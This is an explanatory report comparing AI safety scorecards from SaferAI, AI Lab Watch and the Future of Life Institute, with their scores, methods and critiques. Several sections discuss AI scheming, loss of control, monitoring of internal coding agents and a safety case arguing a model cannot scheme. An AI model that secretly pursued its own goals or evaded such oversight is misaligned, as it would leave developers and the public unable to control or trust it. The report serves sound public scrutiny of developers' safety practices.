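Developers score reasonably well in some areas but much worse in four others. Nine of the twelve get at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. Anthropic gets 100% for specifying how often it will test its models, both by time elapsed and by growth in computing power. Amazon gets 74% for its security measures, which it describes in nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses.

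Almost none of the twelve developers promise to look for unknown risks. Eight score 0% on this and the other four score 10%. NVIDIA, for example, writes that it may test for "emerging risks" but doesn't describe how. Under most frameworks, developers instead monitor a fixed list of two to four familiar categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is a particular problem for companies trying to build capabilities nobody has had before. OpenAI did better in its first framework, where it set up a workstream for finding new categories and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

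No developer scores above 25% on risk tolerance. A few give figures for the scale of harm. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, while OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company states how likely such harm would have to be for it to consider the risk too high. Ziosi and colleagues found the same gap when they compared frameworks with international standards. Without a probability, an outsider cannot tell whether releasing a model was consistent with the company's stated tolerance.

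Some developers also define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer had built equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, though it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The usual defence of such clauses is that a developer that keeps a strict threshold might only lose ground to less careful rivals. But if several frameworks contain such a clause, one developer's decision to cut its safeguards can allow the others to cut theirs.

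Safeguards against loss of control have a median score of 6%. OpenAI has the highest score, 30%, because it describes what it would want to be true of a misaligned model, for instance that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, though it doesn't set measurable thresholds for this. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" for safety but gave no plan for producing one, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches. The low scores probably reflect the state of the science as much as the developers' own work. Still, if a framework only promises research, outsiders can't judge whether the developer will be ready in time.

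Scientific uncertainty is a weaker excuse for low scores on independent oversight than for low scores in any other area. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk is 0%. Only Anthropic clearly has one, its Responsible Scaling Officer, but this officer also makes the final decisions with the chief executive, so it is unclear whether either checks the other. Seven developers score 0% on internal audit, and all twelve score 0% on promising that outside evaluators can write their reports without interference. OpenAI and Naver, however, each score 90% on board oversight.

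Some of these gaps persisted after the paper. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that even recently published or updated frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and independent audits.

### Changes between editions

The first edition, in October 2024, worked quite differently, with SaferAI grading six companies from 0 to 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's post on the ratings, reserved "strong" for grades above 4, and no company came close. *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reports that Anthropic did best, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", and Meta, Mistral and xAI were rated "very weak", with xAI scoring zero. Campos told Chow that the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments made such assessments themselves.

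That edition drew on everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. In July 2025 SaferAI began giving scores as percentages and rating only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for excluding other documents. They doubt that the practices described in older papers continue. Including everything could also bias the results in favour of large companies, which publish far more than small ones. Finally, system cards vary so much in depth, even between models from the same developer, that the team found them hard to score consistently.

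In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind since 2024, but this is a poor measure of whether either company had become more careful, because SaferAI had changed both the evidence it considered and its rating scale. Excluding research papers was bound to disadvantage a company such as Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of safety research and makes few firm commitments.

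SaferAI published its paper in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The overall scores of these five developers barely moved from July, with no change larger than two points. The scores underneath moved a good deal more, as a comparison with the Future of Life Institute's table and its companion, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), makes clear:

| Developer | Identification, July 2025 | Identification, paper | Analysis, July 2025 | Analysis, paper |
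|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 32% | 34% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 22% | 31% | 21% |
| Meta | 33% | 23% | 36% | 27% |
| xAI | 5% | 22% | 31% | 21% |

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in the meantime, and some of their scores fell as a result. But these are the only two developers that Stelling and colleagues name as having revised theirs during the analysis, and Meta still lost 10 points on identification and 9 on analysis. The likeliest explanation is that SaferAI's researchers changed how they scored the same text. On defining a risk tolerance in words, for example, Meta went from 90% to 75%. The July criterion required a tolerance for "most" risks, while the paper's version requires one for "all" of them.

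SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed so that people can compare developers' scores over time. The overall scores look stable enough for that, though partly because changes in different dimensions cancelled out. A change of 5 or even 10 points in one dimension should not count as evidence that a developer has improved or got worse unless the text of its framework has changed.

These percentages are now out of date. SaferAI updated its website in July 2026, and the frameworks had begun to change before then. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34%. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would fall behind without necessarily making the world safer. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining this change at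 length, which some other developers had not done for earlier revisions.

### Good paperwork and good practice

Stelling and colleagues accept that a careful developer whose document has little detail will score too low, and a careless one with a detailed document will score too high. They also accept that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

They reply that they chose practices developers ought to document publicly. A low score then means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management, whatever happens inside the company. They also tell developers worried about being sued over detailed promises that liability is part of the accountability frameworks are supposed to provide.

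This is a good defence of the rating as a judgment of documents, but a weaker one if readers take the percentages as a measure of safety. SaferAI's wording makes that mistake easy. It describes a 90% score as implementation that "appears complete, robust, and mature", although the team read only what developers had written. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) accordingly said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way. It would have been more accurate to say that the company had promised them in exemplary detail.

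SaferAI gives developers no credit for practices they leave out of their frameworks. In July 2026 it published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which concerns Google DeepMind's argument that a model was not capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developer. SaferAI wants this kind of outside scrutiny, but the review would raise Google DeepMind's score only if the company's framework committed it to further reviews. That rule is defensible, since one review doesn't guarantee another, though it means the 20% leaves out things a customer or regulator would want to know.

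The ratings also give limited information about the quality of a developer's safety practices. A developer can score well by promising an external audit, then hire auditors who lack expertise or depend on it for future work. The team says its method cannot detect this, and that doing so would require internal documents and evidence on how well safeguards perform. The scores involve some judgment of quality, such as OpenAI's 90% for showing expertise in how it draws out a model's full abilities, but they mostly reward detail. A developer could probably gain several points by hiring a good technical writer with a background in risk management, without making its models any safer.

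### Is it fair to expect what aviation does?

SaferAI calls its criteria aspirational and says that low scores may be natural in a young field. Aviation, nuclear power and banking developed their practices over decades, often after disasters. Anthropic's score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that it failed a test that a competent company would pass.

One argument for using the benchmark anyway is that some developers say their own products could eventually help to kill thousands of people, so it is reasonable to compare them with other industries in which mistakes can do that. Another is that their frameworks are becoming legal documents. Stelling and colleagues point out that vague wording may be appropriate in a framework that serves mainly to help a company learn and adapt. It is much harder to justify when regulators and the public are meant to rely on the framework, as they are under California's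 SB 53.

The comparison is fairer on some criteria than on others. Banks have long had internal audit departments and risk committees, and a developer could add them to its framework within months, without any scientific breakthrough. The median score of 20% on governance is therefore fair criticism.

AI risks are hard to quantify. Aviation engineers can estimate how often a part will fail because they have tested many such parts and recorded a huge number of flights, but nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks carried out with the help of AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) describes the field as lacking rigorous quantitative methods. It compares two leading proposals: estimating risk scenario by scenario, and setting thresholds with a Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. After a workshop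 with 22 experts, questions remained about how to structure such models, what evidence to put into them and how to check the results. Malcolm Murray and Henry Papadatos, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on SaferAI's ratings, so the raters know that they are marking developers down partly for not doing something that experts have yet to work out.

This is only a partial excuse, however. Choosing a risk tolerance is a decision about values, and a developer can make it without a risk model. For example, it could already state that it will not accept more than a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Showing that its safeguards keep the risk below that level requires new science. SaferAI has separate criteria for the two, and a low score for setting a tolerance reflects much worse on a developer than a low score for showing that its safeguards meet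 it.

The benchmark is probably least fair to smaller or less ambitious developers. SaferAI applies the same 65 criteria to all twelve developers, whether or not their models are close to the danger thresholds. Cohere, which comes last, builds AI for business customers. It leaves nuclear weapons and self-replicating models out of its framework because it considers research on these risks still immature. That reasoning is debatable, but Cohere's score of 8% is less worrying than the same score would be for a company training the world's most capable models.

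## AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by one researcher

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch five months before SaferAI published its first ratings. He ran the scorecard alone, without funding or an organisation's support. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), posted on 30 April, he explained that he had collected actions developers could take to make AI safer and evaluated some leading companies against them. He rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September.

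Stein-Perlman used any public information about what a developer was doing or preparing to do, whereas SaferAI's researchers now read only frameworks. He was also open about having a narrower concern than most raters, introducing himself on the AI Lab Watch home page as someone worried that powerful future AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

### Seven categories and their weights

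The rebuilt scorecard has seven categories, each containing criteria that describe what a developer should do. Stein-Perlman weighted both criteria and categories by how much they currently matter for safety and by how much the public evidence reveals. Without the second factor, a vital safeguard whose details every developer keeps secret would get a large weight, which would mostly magnify the rater's guesses. But readers can't tell whether planning, for example, has a weight of only 6% because it matters less or because outsiders can see little of it.

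These were the scores on 13 July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
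| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Weighted score | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Anthropic earned most of its overall score of 27% in two categories. It scored 44% on risk assessment, which covers testing models for dangerous capabilities, and this added about 12 points to its total. It scored 68% on boosting safety research, which added almost 10. Developers earn points in that category by publishing research on extreme risks and by giving outside researchers mentoring and deep access to models.

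The weights hardly affect the order of the leading three. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. Near the bottom, xAI and Microsoft both have 3%, but they earned it mostly in different categories. About three quarters of xAI's score came from sharing information about risks, where Microsoft got nothing, and about three quarters of Microsoft's came from safety research, where xAI got nothing.

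### The scores for scheming and security

No developer scored above 8% for preventing scheming or above 5% for extreme security. These two categories carry a third of the weight, and Anthropic earned about one of the 33 points available. Stein-Perlman was grading preparation for a more dangerous future, so the low scores don't mean that current models scheme constantly or that anyone could steal them.

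He thought current models showed signs that more capable ones would sometimes scheme to gain power. He believed a developer that couldn't reliably prevent this should prepare to catch some scheming models, and to use models safely even when they might be scheming. He was especially concerned about models that developers use internally, which outsiders are least able to see. Five very different companies, from OpenAI to DeepSeek, all score 2% in this category, so the category is almost no help in comparing them.

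The security standard was also about the future. By the time AI greatly speeds up research, a developer should be able to protect its model weights and code from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. This roughly matches SL5, the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. In *AI companies aren't planning to secure critical model weights* (2025), Stein-Perlman argued that most of the benefit of security requires SL5 and that developers weren't really planning for it. Their published policies aimed at SL3 or SL4.

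He also acknowledged that a developer can't simply demonstrate its level of security to outsiders. A score of 0% could therefore reflect a lack of plans, evidence or both. It is reasonable evidence that a company hadn't published a plan for resisting the strongest attackers, but a poor measure of how well it resists ordinary criminals today.

### Checking developers' conclusions about their tests

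Around the time of the relaunch, Stein-Perlman started a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, to examine whether developers' published test results supported what they said about their models. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), the site was almost the only such analysis.

His criticism of OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, shows how he worked. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but were not there yet. Stein-Perlman compared this conclusion with the four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting that OpenAI reported. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as reaching saturation, meaning it was becoming too easy to be useful for comparing strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts.

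He found no explanation of how those results led to OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI didn't say what score would have changed its conclusion, or how scores on such tests translate into help for a novice. Stein-Perlman thought the results suggested that o3 did have dangerous capabilities, and that they certainly didn't rule them out. The second judgment is much easier to defend. Answering questions better than an expert is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work, and OpenAI could have argued that this difference kept o3 below the threshold, but it hadn't made that argument where outsiders could check it.

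In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he extended the criticism to Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He also argued that developers often underestimate their models through poor elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full abilities in a test. On part of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the previous version, though METR had already got 0.51 from that previous version. Anthropic attributed the gap to differences in infrastructure, and Stein-Perlman admitted that he hadn't investigated how METR calculated its scores. The evidence was clearer for Google DeepMind, whose score on a similar test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it recalculated the result to allow the model several attempts.

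He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples, since developers published too little for a systematic study. One reader objected that tests of this kind also leave out things that make real work hard, such as remembering a long project. If so, a high score overstates what a model can do in practice, and weak elicitation matters less.

Developers soon changed their position on biology. Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that by August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now based their case for safety on blocking harmful answers and preventing theft of the models. This makes his doubts about o3 look reasonable, though it doesn't prove he was right, since the statements concerned newer models.

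He wrote that he didn't know what his findings implied and didn't expect test results to affect developers' safeguards or release decisions much. He had built the site because some experts knew about the problems but nobody had written them up.

### Objections at the launch

The first version of the scorecard drew detailed criticism from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also works on extreme risks. Hendrycks thought the criteria focused too much on rogue AI (systems that escape human control). The site claimed to cover extreme risks in general, yet its criteria for risk assessment seemed to give biological threats less priority than scheming by AI systems. In the training category, a developer got twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people struggle to check) as for red-teaming, which Hendrycks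 considered easier to assess. He concluded that the scorecard was too quirky to create social pressure on developers.

Stein-Perlman thanked him and said that he weakly agreed overall but disagreed on some facts, and that he would defend the project in detail only if readers took the comment to mean it was full of mistakes. The rebuilt version kept the emphasis, with 21% of the weight on scheming alone, but stated his main worry on the home page. Removing the scheming category would raise Anthropic from 27% to about 34% and Google DeepMind from 21% to about 24%, but the top three would stay in the same order.

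Hendrycks's second objection was that the security scores seemed reversed, because large technology companies have spent years protecting valuable assets, including cloud services, while Anthropic and OpenAI were startups. When the same point came up on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stein-Perlman agreed that Google probably had better security than either startup, but said he couldn't capture this with objective criteria and public information. He asked for suggestions. The reply mentioned that Google reliably uses YubiKeys, physical devices that staff need in order to log in, but offered no full checklist. In the 2025 version, Google DeepMind narrowly led on security, and Microsoft still scored nothing.

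This objection was the most damaging of the three, because Stein-Perlman accepted that the scores were probably misleading. A disclaimer helps careful readers, but the misleading scores still count toward the total.

Hendrycks also thought that voluntary commitments, which a developer can easily break, earned too many points. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that Microsoft deserved more than 1% for risk assessment, partly because it had signed the White House commitments. Another reader wanted more credit for promises, citing OpenAI's pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI had promised only 20% of what it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. With computing power growing so quickly, that might be very little by 2027.

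A month later, in *AI companies' commitments* (2024), he argued that promises are valuable because announcing a good action draws attention to it and makes the developer more likely to carry it out. He also wrote that the developer should demonstrate that it is doing so. He listed developers' commitments on a separate page, unconnected to the scores.

This disagreement arose from a problem that Stein-Perlman never fully solved. The launch criteria gave points for particular safeguards, such as checking customers' identities, even though models at the time might not have been dangerous enough to need them. When a commenter pointed this out, he agreed that it was a flaw and suggested also crediting developers that showed they were ready to add the safeguard at a sensible threshold. But a developer could then earn points for what it said it would do. In the rebuilt version, he put more emphasis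 on readiness by asking developers to prepare to prevent catastrophic misuse once their models could enable it. This standard is fairer for current models but harder to verify.

### What does 37% mean?

The relaunch prompted a dispute about the percentages. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site displayed so many of them. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of real information, and that he knew of no design that would make them less prominent without losing their value. Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the site, added that the numbers helped readers find where to look in what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

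Another commenter, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Nobody in the thread answered. OpenAI's score for boosting safety research was later 37%, and readers have to click through to the criteria to learn whether OpenAI did about a third of what Stein-Perlman wanted, did all of it poorly, or did one heavily weighted thing well.

On AI Lab Watch itself, he called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". Relying more on the words is the right way to use the site. The gap between Anthropic's 27% and Meta's 5% is probably too large to come only from his judgment calls, but the gap between Google DeepMind's 21% and OpenAI's 17% could easily come from them. When he launched the site, he also gave readers a spreadsheet so they could try different weights.

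### The end of the project

At launch, Stein-Perlman said he planned to keep the site up to date, but that feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on it or mostly dropped it. He had originally hoped to attract public attention, but realised some weeks before launching that he wouldn't. He thought a scorecard designed to do so would need a credible organisation to endorse it, recognised experts to do the scoring, and criteria less focused on existential risk. He expected someone else to produce one soon, and asked for help finding an institutional home for his site.

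Reletter's directory page for Stein-Perlman's newsletter, *AI Lab Watch*, lists 20 issues, the last from September 2025. His Effective Altruism Forum profile later described him as researching donation opportunities, with AI Lab Watch as previous work. He doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he stopped.

Working alone let him respond quickly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, he read the system card and had a page about it on his companion site the following week. But when his attention moved elsewhere, nobody took over the scoring. The July scores were soon out of date because xAI published its first model card and a new framework that August. Readers also can't use his 2024 and 2025 scores to tell whether developers improved, because he rewrote the scorecard's content in between.

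An organisation can also abandon a rating, but it can assign the work to someone else. Stein-Perlman's scorecard was difficult to hand over because it relied on so many of his own judgments, such as what counted as good preparation for scheming and how much weight to give a promise. The facts he collected are easier to reuse, and the Future of Life Institute has used his list of developers' safety research for its AI Safety Index.

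## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index is roughly the kind of scorecard that Stein-Perlman thought could reach the public. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on leading developers, and a panel of outside experts uses it to assign letter grades. In the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, Anthropic ranked first of nine developers with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

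The Future of Life Institute publishes two editions of the index a year. In late August 2026, it still listed the July edition as its latest. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the previous winter's edition on 2 December, so the next one may be close.

### From a leaderboard to a grading sheet

The institute looks for developers that have released the most capable models available, or that did so earlier and are still investing heavily. On 11 April 2026 it consulted Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' preferences. It also includes at least one developer from each of North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model near the top at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continuing research.

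The nine developers face 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, tampering with safeguards, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance |
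| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for very powerful AI, monitoring of internal use, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure, whistleblowing policies and how the company treats people who speak up |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publication of models' instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on regulation |

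An indicator in the index is mostly a heading under which the institute lists facts. Few indicators have a score and none has a fixed weight, which is the main difference from SaferAI's criteria.

The index uses facts from system cards, research papers, company policies and news reports published up to 3 June 2026. The institute also emailed the nine developers a 35-question survey on 20 April to fill gaps in that information, such as how they handle internal complaints, and five answered.

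Much of the index's evidence comes from other raters. SaferAI supplied the structure of the Safety Frameworks domain and the evidence behind its own ratings, though the panel did all the grading. The institute extended Stein-Perlman's list of safety research from July 2025 to May 2026 and added developers he had left out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks, helped with the analysis of whistleblowing policies. The benchmark results come from Stanford's HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, the TrustLLM project and the Center for AI Safety. An error in any of these sources can carry over into the index. Because the index draws on SaferAI's work, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

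Staff arrange everything in six grading sheets, one for each domain, with the developers side by side. They add summaries of the EU's Code of Practice, American state laws and Chinese regulation. They include Chinese regulation because developers in China make fewer voluntary promises, which may be because the government tells them more directly what to do.

Seven experts then grade the sheets. Five are professors who work on AI: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng. The others are Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth-led advocacy group Encode. Reviewers grade only the domains that match their expertise and decide for themselves which indicators matter most. A short scale defines each letter grade. In Risk Assessment, for example, a C means the company runs partial tests with little outside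 input and has serious harms mostly under control.

The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores. Existential Safety therefore counts as much as Current Harms, and one of the four governance indicators is likely to affect the total more than one of the ten on information sharing.

### What the panel saw about Anthropic and OpenAI

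One indicator in Risk Assessment covers whether outsiders tested a model before its release and how independent they were. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the panel saw that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model's hacking skills and looked for signs of misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with its developer's intentions. The government testers could read the model's full written reasoning, and Anthropic allowed them to publish after a company review. The sheet has no information on when the tests took place or on any financial ties.

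The entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is much longer. It lists three private organisations, Apollo Research, which looked for deception; SecureBio, which tested biological capabilities; and Irregular, which tested cyberattacks. The British institute and its American counterpart also took part. Some testers had access for two to three weeks, and some could use a version of the model without its usual refusals. OpenAI disclosed that it offers to pay testers, regardless of the result, and that it has the final say on what its system cards include. It also disclosed that many employees were already using the model before the outside tests finished.

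OpenAI narrowly leads this domain, and two reviewers considered its coverage of risks the broadest. But its openness also gave the panel more to criticise. The Future of Life Institute faults OpenAI for testing late and calls it the only developer to disclose the timing of its tests. However, the sheet also records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use. Anthropic disclosed nothing about timing, so reviewers could not make the same complaint about it.

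In Governance and Accountability, one indicator measures the quality of whistleblowing policies. The institute's staff score this indicator themselves, rating each of 29 items from 0 to 10 and counting missing information as 0. They average the items within each of five groups, then average the group averages. Anthropic gets 5.7 and OpenAI 5.4.

Those similar totals come from different strengths. Anthropic gets 10 for letting investigators and anonymous employees exchange messages securely, while OpenAI gets 0. OpenAI gets 10 each for acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months, and Anthropic gets 0 for both. Neither earns anything for checking that its system works, for example through an outside audit.

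A difference of 0.3 can hardly explain why Anthropic received a B in this domain and OpenAI a C. The panel also saw evidence on company structure and on what had happened to employees who objected. Reviewers thought OpenAI's record did not match its policy. They mentioned its dismissal of an executive who had opposed a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT, though OpenAI gave a different reason for the dismissal. They may well be right to put conduct ahead of written policy, but nobody outside the panel can see how much weight each reviewer gave to conduct.

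Other parts of the sheets are nearly blank. The institute found no independent review of internal safety tests at any of the nine developers. It also found no human uplift trial of any flagship model. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model. Anthropic had run uplift trials on Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7, so reviewers had to decide how much credit to give the earlier trials.

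### The Summer 2026 grades

| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
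| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The leading three are well ahead of the rest. All of them get their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 apart, so their order isn't meaningful.

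These grades describe developers as they were in early June. For instance, the panel judged OpenAI on GPT-5.5, but OpenAI has since released Astra under its rules for critical cyber capabilities.

### How scores become letters

The institute uses the American grade point scale, with 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F. Anthropic's six domain grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3. They average 2.55, but Anthropic's reported score is 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) it received.

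Both oddities disappear if the institute rounds down, giving each score the highest letter whose value it reaches. The Future of Life Institute calls the values "grade boundaries" without explaining further, but the rule fits all nine developers, and rounding to the nearest letter would give six of them a different grade:

| Developer | Average of domain letters | Reported score | Nearest letter | Published letter |
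|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.66 | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.87 | D | D- |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.33 | F | F |

The reported overall score is always higher than the average of the domain letters, as one would expect if the institute also rounds domain scores down to a letter. Meta's figures almost prove that it does. If the institute instead rounded domain scores to the nearest letter, a D+ could stand for at most 1.5, a C- for at most 1.85 and an F for at most 0.35. Meta's letters would then allow an overall score of at most about 1.26, but Meta got 1.32.

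OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C because the index rounds scores down to the nearest grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI a C+ for a score of 2.31. In the Summer 2026 edition, the score fell by 0.03 to 2.28, below the 2.3 boundary for a C+. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but it kept its C. The text of the Summer 2026 edition still gives OpenAI a C+ in one place, which looks like an editing error because only the C in the table fits the rounding rule.

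If all seven reviewers graded a domain and just one had given OpenAI a full letter more, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024 (1 ÷ 7 ÷ 6), probably enough for a C+.

Rounding has its largest effect at the bottom of the scale, where an F covers everything from 0 to just under 0.7, a wider range than any other letter below an A. xAI and Mistral both have an F, though xAI's score is twice Mistral's and only 0.05 short of a D-. The numbers are better than the letters for comparing companies, provided readers ignore small differences.

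### Why nobody scores above D+ for existential safety

This domain concerns future AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities, and the danger that people lose control of them. To meet the grading sheet's very high standard, a developer needs a detailed technical plan for controlling such systems, ways to detect one that is secretly pursuing its own goals, and clear criteria for halting development. It also needs plans to keep out well-resourced state hackers, stop insiders from using AI to seize political power, and share the benefits if machines replace most workers.

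The institute found no explicit strategy of this kind at any developer. It also found no quantitative safety plans, which would put a numerical limit on the chance that control fails.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored above an F mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers. Between 2023 and May 2026, the institute counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta and 4 from Alibaba. It found none from the other four. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a British-led fund for independent research. It also uses an AI model to monitor its internal coding agents and alert staff to suspicious actions.

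Several reviewers doubted that the research is heading in the right direction. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is central to Anthropic's plans. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention" and that interpretability leaves out how people use models. Another argued that alignment, or getting a model to do what people want, can itself contribute to harm, since a chatbot may go along with a user's delusions or help an attacker.

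The first objection is only partly convincing. A developer that discovers dangerous behaviour can decide not to release the model, so detection can help prevent harm. This depends on a firm commitment to act on what is found, and the panel thought such commitments had weakened.

The reviewers' requests vary by developer. They want Anthropic to take prevention as seriously as detection, and OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before most employees have access to a model. They want xAI to build a substantial safety team, and Mistral to engage with risks that its leaders tend to play down. They also want the three Chinese developers to do more safety research of their own, because waiting for government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

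As with SaferAI's criteria on risk tolerance, the low grades are fairer as criticism of decisions developers haven't made than of gaps in the science. A developer could already write down when it would stop, or who may use a new model internally.

The standard also does little to separate the weaker developers. In April 2026 Meta added loss of control to its safety framework, with two scenarios in which controls on a model fail, but it got the same F as DeepSeek, for which the institute found no strategy. The pattern was similar in the Winter 2025 edition, when no developer scored above a D and five of the eight failed. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had some of the worst grades possible.

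### Changes across four editions

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in late 2024, with seven experts grading six companies. Further editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The index covered eight developers by December 2025. Mistral was added in July 2026 and received an F, but it has no earlier grade to show whether it is getting worse.

The two most recent editions are the easiest to compare because they share 35 indicators and most of the panel:

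| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | -0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | -0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | -0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | -0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | -0.11 |

The changes for the leading three are too small to interpret, because Trager was new to the panel and one new reviewer could account for them.

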